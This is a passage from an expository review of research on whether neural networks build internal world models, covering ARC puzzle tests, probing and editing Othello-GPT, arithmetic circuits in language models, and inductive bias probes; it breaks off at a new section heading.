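These results call for caution because people saw coloured grids while the models saw numbers, so people could not use the code numbers as a shortcut. A stated rule also may not be the one that produced the answer. The stated rules matched the finished grids in more than 90% of cases, but a model could have found the answer first and then written a rule to fit it.

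Beger and colleagues also altered the puzzles by replacing the ten code digits, which were arbitrary labels, with symbols such as "!" and "?". In two runs on the original ARC puzzles, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% and 81% with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. On a harder set, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. These drops are better evidence of reliance on familiar surface features than a drop in base-nine addition would be, because the altered puzzles need exactly the same reasoning as the originals. However, the researchers call the test preliminary, and strings of symbols may be harder for a model to read than strings of digits.

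A model that has learned a puzzle's rule should be able to use it for more than solving the puzzle. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on 400 ARC puzzles. As well as solving each puzzle, the models had to write the rule as a program, sort correct examples from incorrect ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a starting one. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

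Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time. To see how much the variety of tests mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and the same test repeated five times did so in 20.2%. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of these failures, but using different tests exposed some more.

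### When the model can write down the state

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this changes what a behavioural test measures. With the push-button lamp, for example, a model that can write "on" or "off" after each input doesn't need a shortcut. It only has to look at the last word it wrote and the next input, using a rule with four cases:

| Last word written | Next input: press | Next input: no press |
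|---|---|---|
| **on** | Write "off" | Write "on" |
| **off** | Write "on" | Write "off" |

The text now holds the state. If the final answer is right, the model has learned the four-case rule and used its notes to track the lamp, but its activations may never have represented anything beyond the current step. If the answer is wrong, the model may still know the rule and have skipped an input while copying.

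A tester can find out how much a model's written notes matter by asking for the answer with and without them. If accuracy drops to chance without the notes, the model was relying on them to store the state. The tester can also change one word in the notes, from "on" to "off", and let the model continue. If the later states and the final answer change accordingly, the model was using what it had written. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably getting the state from somewhere else or checking its notes against the original record.

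Coherence tests still apply to a model that writes out its reasoning, but they measure the model and its written reasoning together. Writing out the reasoning doesn't guarantee coherence. The eight models that Vafa and colleagues tested on logic puzzles did so and still gave different verdicts after equivalent clues.

### World models written as programs

Models can also write down a whole world model as a program that lists the possible states, the available actions and what each action leads to. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how good these programs are, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One part of the study used descriptions of nine simple games, for which the researchers had written their own reference versions. Each model wrote three programs for each game, for a total of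 135.

Of these, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 had the same structure as the reference. The researchers ignored differences in names and order, and compared what could happen in the first three steps. They measured coverage, the share of the reference structure that a program reproduced, and precision, the share of the program's structure that the reference supported. The two combine into a single score:

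F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

A program that contained the whole reference plus three times as much other material would have a coverage of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. The average F1 in the study was 0.366.

Every model had higher coverage than precision, so the main error was adding structure that didn't belong. Claude Opus 5 did this most. For a bidding game with two possible bids, it produced a program with 101 states that allowed four bids, although the description ruled out invented amounts. In less clearly defined situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five models instead mostly left things out.

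A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because two people could reasonably divide the same game into different states, and the scoring penalises such differences. Average F1 varied more between games (from 0.095 to 0.634) than between models, which suggests that some descriptions allowed several good answers. The models might also have done better with written reasoning, which the researchers had switched off. But ambiguity doesn't explain the extra bids, which contradicted an explicit instruction. The models were also inconsistent across attempts, and only four of the 45 combinations of model and game matched the reference all three times.

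Even a perfect program would be weak evidence about what is inside the model that wrote it, because the model may not use the program's rules to produce its other answers. For example, a language model could write the rules of a well-known game from memory and then choose its moves by some other method.

In *PotARCin*, models sometimes wrote a program that solved all of an ARC puzzle's examples, then misjudged other examples or invented ones that broke their own rule. When the program was correct and the answer to a related test was wrong, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. The existence of such cases matters more than the percentage, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a fully correct program. Each test took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't look back at the program, and whatever had let it write the correct rule didn't reliably guide its other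 answers.

Failing to describe something also doesn't show that a person or model has no internal model of it. The transformers trained on taxi routes could produce only directions, so they couldn't have described Manhattan however good their internal map was. People in the water-glass experiments could tilt a glass to about the right angle without being able to answer a direct question about it.

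If another program uses the written model to plan, the combined system does have a world model, and anyone can read and check that model. Mistakes in the model also directly affect the system's plans. In the bidding game, the two invented bids would give the planner strategies that don't exist in the real game, and even a flawless planner might choose one of them.

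## Looking inside: probes, edits and circuits

A tester who can read a network's activations can look for a world model there, instead of asking the network to describe its world or inferring a model from its answers. Researchers have taken this approach furthest with Othello, the board game that Vafa and colleagues also used.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. All trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not whose discs are on them, because a disc can change colour many times.

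In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Each square was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours or that there was a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 games between strong human players.

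After training on random games, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed from the training data every game that opened with C4, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%. The network could have seen some of the same positions through other move sequences, but to recognise a position reached by a new sequence, it would already need some representation of the board.

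### Reading the board

At each layer, the activations for a move are a list of 512 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, using separate weights for "black", "white" and "empty". Its answer is the label with the highest total. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with an extra layer between the 512 numbers and the totals. Li and colleagues trained both kinds to identify the contents of each square. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

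| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe** | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| **Nonlinear probe** | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The 1.7% is weaker evidence of an internal board than it looks, because a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own. The textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe may have computed the board itself. The untrained network partly answers this objection, since its activations still contain information about the moves and the same kind of probe couldn't turn that information into a board. But training might still have put the moves into a form that made the board easier for the probe to compute.

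A control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, tests the probe more directly. Researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, such as an arbitrary category for each word. Nothing in its training would lead the network to represent random labels, so the probe's accuracy on them shows how much it can learn by itself. If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its high score is little evidence about the network. If it scores only 40% on the random labels, the 97% mostly reflects information in the activations.

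Even a probe that passes this test shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, probes could recover the board from the championship network, but Vafa and colleagues found that the network rarely finished a game legally when random moves replaced some of its own.

### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited that representation. They kept the input moves the same and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe decoded a different disc on one chosen square, then let the network finish its prediction.

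An edit has precise consequences. Suppose it is black's turn, D1 is empty, and no other line makes a move there legal:

| A1 | B1 | C1 | Can black play D1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | white | white | Yes |
| black | white | **black** | No |
| black | **black** | white | Yes |
| **white** | white | white | No |

The top row shows the original position, and each other row has one disc changed. Changing C1 should remove D1 from the predicted moves, but changing B1 should not. If editing the activations merely disrupted the network, its predictions would be unlikely to be correct in every case.

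The researchers made 1,000 edits that produced boards from possible games and another 1,000 that produced boards no legal game can reach. They counted an error for each illegal move the network treated as legal and each legal move it missed:

| | Errors without an edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Reachable boards** | 2.23 | 0.22 |
| **Unreachable boards** | 1.76 | 0.18 |

The unreachable boards are the strongest part of this evidence. No sequence of moves leads to them, so the network can't have predicted correctly by relying on a similar game. It must have used something that can represent boards in general.

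The edits also revealed some redundancy. In one example, the researchers changed the representation of a disc in the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back, presumably because the network was still using the unedited moves. They then repeated the edit at every later layer. This makes the result slightly less natural, because no ordinary game would repeatedly push the network towards a board that contradicts its input.

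The success rate of edits can also measure how much a network depends on its represented state. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) edited the cube state represented inside networks that solve Rubik's cubes, then checked whether the next move suited the edited cube. Edits succeeded more often in networks explicitly trained to model the cube, which suggests that these networks relied more on the represented state.

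### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's board representation was nonlinear, because linear probes decoded it poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those probes did poorly because they were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white, while Othello-GPT represents whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

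Some simple algebra shows why this matters. Let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Let m be 1 when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

c = t × m

A linear probe can add multiples of t and m but can't multiply one by the other. So if the activations contain t and m, the probe can read "mine" or "yours" directly but can't work out the colour. It can still tell empty squares from occupied ones, which probably explains why the linear colour probes beat guessing.

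With the squares coded as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the linear colour probe and 98.7% for the nonlinear one. The linear probes' accuracy largely settles the worry that the nonlinear probe had computed the board itself, because a linear probe can do so little computing. Edits also became simpler. The researchers could turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the original method.

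Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how well somebody could guess the board without working out any flips. A record of who first played on each square, with no disc ever changing colour, gives the right contents about 80% of the time. Garg calls this the floor, and measures how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

(probe's accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

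His linear colour probe scored 74.5%, below the floor, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. The nonlinear colour probe scored 89% and closed 45% of the gap. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe scored 98.6% and closed 92%.

Other well-known probing results look less secure by this measure. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to predict where places are from the activations of the language model Llama 2. For places around the world, the probe on the largest version explained 91% of the variation, while the spelling of the names alone explained 61%. For places in New York City, the figures were 36% and 33%, so the probe may have found little more than the borough names and numbers in the text. In another study, probes identified the age group of a chatbot's user with up to 98% accuracy, but a simple classifier given only the words of the conversation did equally well.

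In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text usually didn't help and often made performance worse.

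Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's instead of using probes. They report up to 99% accuracy, even when the method had no information about which activations belonged together, and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. That claim seems too strong. The match shows that different models learn similar features from the same games, but those features could as easily be heuristics as a representation of the board. The edits are better evidence because they test what the features do.

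### The board late in the game

If Othello-GPT always used its internal board to choose moves, the complete board should appear in its layers before the legal moves do. Nanda and colleagues found that this is often untrue in the second half of a game. From about move 30, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than all 64 squares. This happened more often as the game went on, and the probes also became less accurate.

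They suggest that late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves, the network can use simpler methods that don't require the whole board. But edits after move 30 still cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board. It apparently uses both methods at once.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves also rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Some of this increase may come from passes, which happen when a player has no legal move. The input doesn't mark passes, and they are more common late in the game. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall, but it is unclear how much of the increase passes explain.

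### How the network works out the board

Edits show that the represented board affects the predicted moves, but not how the network turns a list of moves into a board. Empty squares are easy to identify because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that first-layer attention copies the earlier moves forward, and that a probe could then tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time.

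Working out who owns each disc is harder. In 2024, a team of researchers individually examined Othello-GPT's neurons, the single units in the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. They found one in the second layer that becomes active when a player has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the model's representation of the board towards that player owning B4, C4 and D4.

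This is a heuristic. Suppose white has just played A4 and there are black discs on B4 and C4. If D4 is white, white has trapped the two black discs and they turn white, so the neuron is right. But if B4, C4, D4 and E4 are all black and F4 is empty, white has trapped nothing along this line, and the neuron is wrong about all three squares. A4 would then have been legal because of some other line. The researchers found that when this neuron made a mistake, later layers usually corrected the board.

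The network's representation of a square often changed back and forth during the first few layers, as one would expect if the network were combining many unreliable rules. The team concluded that the network probably computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", although they couldn't exclude a more unified method alongside the rules.

They found a similar arrangement for choosing moves. A move to a square is legal if a line of the opponent's discs leads from it to one of the mover's own. The board has 1,036 such patterns, counting each starting square, direction and length separately. The team found 610 neurons that each detected patterns making one particular move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. Together, such neurons in three of the middle layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. The true coverage may be nearer 81%, because 76 of the patterns involve moves to the four centre squares,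 which are never empty.

When the team turned off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers, the probability of its move fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, while the probability of other moves hardly changed. The effect is small, since each move should have a probability of about 10% when ten are legal. Turning off similar neurons in the last layer raised the probability by 15 points on average. Those neurons seem to lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have raised too much, which would help the network give every legal move the same probability.

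Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a short decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. Replacing the well-explained neurons with their trees left the network's predictions mostly intact, while removing those neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

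Singh and colleagues also chose two patterns that make the same square legal and turned off the neurons for only one of them. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions containing that pattern, but in only 8% of positions containing the other. This shows that the neurons do what their trees describe. But the probability usually didn't fall that far, so something else must also have been supporting the move, and more than half of the neurons in the layer had no tree that described them well. Singh and colleagues mention that another researcher, Maar, had found circuits that update the ownership of discs across the whole board, which don't fit the picture of separate local rules.

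### Can a list of rules be an algorithm?

A short computer program can play Othello perfectly by updating the board after every move. A transformer can't update the board this way, which helps explain why the network uses hundreds of rules. When Othello-GPT processes move 40, each layer can use only what lower layers produced for earlier moves. If the board after move 39 is complete at layer five, the first layer that can use it for move 40 is layer six, and by then the new board should already be complete. The network therefore has to build each board from unfinished versions of earlier ones.

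Liu and colleagues' general shortcut, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs, doesn't look practical either, because the network would have to represent what a series of moves does to every possible board. Nobody has ruled out a compact method for Othello that fits into eight layers, but the network's use of rough local rules may reflect its design more than any failure to learn the game.

A list of local rules can also implement a single algorithm. All 1,036 patterns follow from the instruction to look in every direction from each empty square for a line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the mover's own. An ordinary program would check these lines one after another, but a network checks them all at once, so it needs separate neurons for them. Examining those neurons one by one would reveal hundreds of seemingly unrelated checks, even if together they followed the rule exactly.

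This defence works better for choosing moves than for working out the board. The neurons that detect legal moves are almost always right, and together they form a nearly complete set. The A4 neuron is often wrong, and it applies its rule at only one place on the board. To defend the whole network this way, researchers would have to show that other neurons apply the same rule elsewhere and that the corrections in later layers also follow a general pattern.

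### Adding by turning dials

Researchers disagree in a similar way about arithmetic. The best-understood case is a small transformer that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around to zero at a limit, like hours on a clock. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe earlier work, which found that some of these networks represent each number as an angle and add the angles, a method called the Clock algorithm.

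On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, or one full turn and 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. A network doesn't store the angles themselves, but it can store their sines and cosines, and combine them with the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and a similar one for the sine. For 240 and 210 degrees, these give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the 3 o'clock position. This is an exact shortcut, since it never counts forward hour by hour. Other small networks learned a different trigonometric method, known as the Pizza algorithm, so even such a simple task doesn't determine the method.

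Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in three ordinary language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while the models added numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a position on several dials at once, together with a straight line that grows with the number. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. Since a line and a circle together make a spiral, they call this representation a helix. For 47 + 35, the dials work like this:

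| Dial | 47 | 35 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 units** | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | The answer is even |
| **5 units** | 144° | 0° | 144° | It is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| **10 units** | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | It ends in 2 |
| **100 units** | 169.2° | 126° | 295.2° | It is 82, or 182 |

The other dials are useful because one unit on the dial of 100 is only 3.6 degrees, so a small error in reading it changes the answer. If a network can read it only to within 15 degrees, the answer could be anything from 78 to 86. One unit on the dial of 10 is 36 degrees, so the same error doesn't change the last digit, which is 2. The only number from 78 to 86 that ends in 2 is 82. The straight line shows whether the total is nearer 82 or 182.

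To check that the models use the helix, the researchers replaced the activations for one number in a sum with the helix's version of another number's activations, then measured how far the output moved towards the new answer. In GPT-J, this raised the new answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the new number's full activations and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size as the helix. The nine numbers that describe the helix therefore contain most of the information GPT-J uses to add.

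In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 mainly build the helix for the answer, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into a word. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, so they haven't shown that the model uses the trigonometric identity. The helix also worked less well than the general-purpose summary for some other tasks, such as integer division, and it mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

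### Adding with a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had examined similar models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that they use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. Some respond when the answer is in a certain range, and others when a number leaves a particular remainder on division.

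One of their examples is 226 − 68 = 158. A neuron in layer 24 is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. The other two rules below are made up, but they are of kinds the researchers found:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 156 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
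| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No single rule identifies 158, but it is the only number that satisfies all three. The real network uses far more rules, and they vary in strength.

When the researchers turned off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by 29 points from an average of 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The model could often still find the answer because other rules also supported it. More rules supported the correct answer on the sums it got wrong than on those it got right, but their combined effect was weaker, so its mistakes seem to come from weak rules rather than missing ones.

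The bag of heuristics and the helix may describe the same thing. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 8 depends on the 10-unit dial, and one that responds to even numbers depends on the 2-unit dial. A neuron that responds to a range could depend on the 100-unit dial or the straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons rises and falls mainly with those same four periods. Formulas fitted to these neurons preserved about three-quarters of the performance that the real neurons provided.

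The accounts still differ on how much the rules have in common. If each neuron had memorised its own rule, there would be no reason for the numbers to lie on a shared helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no effect on the models' answers, so the real order matters. But Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and the helix's weaker results on other tasks support this view.

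*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) mentions another account, by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in which one pathway computes the rough size of the answer and another computes the fine detail. The dials of 100 and 10 complement each other in a similar way.

Naganna and colleagues tested whether these neurons depend on the wording of a problem. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as plain sums, short stories and Python code, and found a core of neurons that mattered in all three forms. These neurons generally followed the same kinds of rule in each. So even if the models calculate with heuristics, those heuristics apply to the numbers rather than the surrounding wording.

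When a model got a calculation right in one form and wrong in another, the researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures came from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But the copied neurons are in the later layers, where a probe can already read the answer, so the copying may have pasted in the correct answer. Their control, copying activity from a different calculation, doesn't rule this out, because it would paste in a different answer.

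### A structured state and local rules

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the representations in these networks can be more orderly than the rules that work on them. A linear probe for Othello uses 192 lists of weights, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents, and nothing in the probe connects them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that all 192 can be built from 64 codes for the squares and three for the contents. In their notation, the board is

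B = Σ r_s f_y(s)ᵀ

where r_s is the code for square s, and f_y(s) is the code for whatever is on it. The sum runs over all the squares. This description needs little more than half as many numbers as the separate probes and reads the board with the same 99% accuracy. The codes for the squares also reflect the board's layout, which nobody had given the network. Edits based on these codes left almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several squares at once.

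*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on mixtures of two games with different rules. In one variant, only the discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour, while in another, trapped discs disappear. The networks represented the board in largely the same way for both games, since a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. Where the two games' rules gave different results, the network relied on a signal in its middle layers for which game it was playing, and editing that signal could change which rules it followed. The representation of the board is therefore at least partly separate from the rules for updating it.

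*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku organises its state around the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than cell by cell. Separate local components then check whether each constraint holds.

A network can represent the true state of its world and still compute it with many local rules. A world model, as defined earlier, requires only that a represented state produces the answers, and Othello-GPT meets that requirement for most of a game after training on random moves. How the network computes the state still matters, because it affects where the network is likely to fail. The A4 neuron, for example, should cause the most trouble when black holds B4 to E4, F4 is empty, and white plays A4 to trap discs along another line. A tester can collect such positions and check whether the later layers always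 correct the board in time.

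## What a model learns next: tests by fine-tuning on small datasets

If a network represents the state of its world, that should affect what it learns next. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called the inductive bias probe. It fine-tunes many copies of a trained network, each on a small made-up task, then compares the answers each copy gives to new inputs. Unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't read activations.

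In the simplest version, every task gives each state a random label, 0 or 1. The label therefore depends on the state and nothing else. A small dataset leaves the labels of many states open, so there is often no correct answer to score. The researchers look instead at which inputs get the same answer. If m(x) is a copy's answer to input x, and φ(x) is the state that x leads to, the two scores are

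R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

averaged over many tasks and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, by giving the same answer to inputs that share one. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, by giving different answers to inputs that don't.

The push-button lamp shows how this works. Take four inputs: no presses and two presses, which leave the lamp off, and one press and three presses, which leave it on. Four copies of a network each learn a different pair of labels from two examples, no presses and one press. Suppose the network relies on the rule "any press means the lamp is on". Its copies will give two and three presses the label they learned for one press:

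| Labels for off and on | No presses (off) | Two presses (off) | One press (on) | Three presses (on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 and 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1 and 0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0 and 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1 and 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network gives the same answer to inputs with the same state in six of eight comparisons, so R-IB is 0.75. It gives different answers to inputs with different states in four of 16, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that tracked the lamp would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because two of the four tasks give both states the same label. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

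Neither R-IB nor D-IB means much alone. A network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a D-IB of 0.5, the same as the network that tracks the lamp.

### Forces on planets

In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote the positions as 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth that of a baseline that predicted no movement.

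In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar states.

A more concrete test used the force of gravity between a planet and its star:

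F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If a planet moves twice as far away, the force falls to a quarter. Someone who knows this law and the force at one moment can work out the force everywhere else on the orbit. The researchers gave the network the true forces for 1% of the observations in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

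They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. They got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five laws didn't include the distance r.

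The data and the search method were good enough to find the right law. The search found Newton's formula in all five samples when applied to a simple program that had the true state and copied the forces from the two most similar cases it had seen. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did just as badly as the original, so the problem wasn't that planets are so much lighter than stars.

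It is less clear that the network "constructs different laws for each sample", as Vafa and colleagues put it. Symbolic regression returns a formula whatever numbers it receives. If the predictions were mostly error, each sample would lead to a different formula, and none would describe anything the network does. The five formulas are good evidence that the network didn't learn Newton's law from the examples, but weak evidence about what it learned instead.

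### A line and a board

Vafa and colleagues also tested five kinds of network on two simpler worlds. One is a line with five positions, on which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put. The other is Othello. The networks were a transformer, two older designs (RNN and LSTM) and two newer ones (Mamba and Mamba-2). All but the transformer read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. After training, at least 99% of every network's top predictions were legal moves. Each cell below gives the score of the untrained network, then the score of the trained one.

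| | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RNN** | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| **LSTM** | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| **Transformer** | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| **Mamba** | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| **Mamba-2** | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

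In the line task, training made every network respect states more, but none came close to perfect. They did much better when the line had only two or three positions. In Othello, training left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB. By this measure, training on 20 million games taught it nothing about the board that helped it learn during fine-tuning. Some of the untrained networks' high D-IB scores are probably noise. For example, the untrained RNN scores almost exactly what random guessing would.

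But the same paper contains results that point the other way. The researchers also fine-tuned the networks on three ordinary questions about the board. The transformer's accuracy was:

| Question | Untrained | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

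Training on Othello helped all five networks on all three questions, so the transformer had learned something useful about the board that the inductive bias probe didn't detect.

The random labels may explain this. Two boards that differ by one disc are no more likely to share a label than two boards with nothing in common. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give near-identical boards the same answer, which is sensible for almost any real question about Othello but lowers D-IB. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples, the trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500, it had an R-IB of 0.58 and a D-IB of 0.85. It's hard to say which pair of scores describes the network's inductive bias.

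Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe learn the three board questions better, but their correlations don't support this. They combine the probe's two scores into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy, without giving the signs. The correlations recalculated from the published scores are almost exactly the same size, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with higher ratios tended to be less accurate. Most of this negative relationship comes from the untrained RNN, whose near-random answers give it a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 5.

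### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't group games by the board, they may group them by the set of legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues suspected this because a network needs only that set to predict the next token. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves.

To check, they split D-IB in two. One part compares different boards with the same legal moves, and the other compares boards with different legal moves. If the networks group boards by their legal moves, the first number should be lower, and it was for all five networks. The transformer scored 0.46 on boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the others, and the RNN scored 0.52 and 0.80. The gap was smaller on the line, where the transformer scored 0.63 and 0.71.

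The researchers also fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, its board often still had the same legal moves as the real one.

Similarity could also produce some of this pattern. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, but they are also close together, at 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for pairs with different legal moves. A network that only confused neighbouring positions would show the same gap. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also look more alike. The wrongly drawn boards are better evidence because they show which errors the networks make.

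Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how such a preference could arise. Training a network to predict a move directly improves its representation of the squares that affect that move. Its representation of the other squares improves indirectly, in two ways. Later predictions use the activations from earlier moves, so training also leads the network to store information it will need later. And because the network uses the same parameters at every move, what it learns about a square when that square affects the prediction also improves its representation of the square at other moves.

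Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello network and measured these influences separately. The direct influence was clearly positive for squares that affected the next legal moves. For the other squares, it was indistinguishable from zero, but the two indirect influences were positive. Linear probes were more accurate at every layer on the squares that affected the next legal moves, but did better than chance on the others. So the network learns the whole board, but less reliably for squares that don't affect the next move.

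### Ellipses instead of forces

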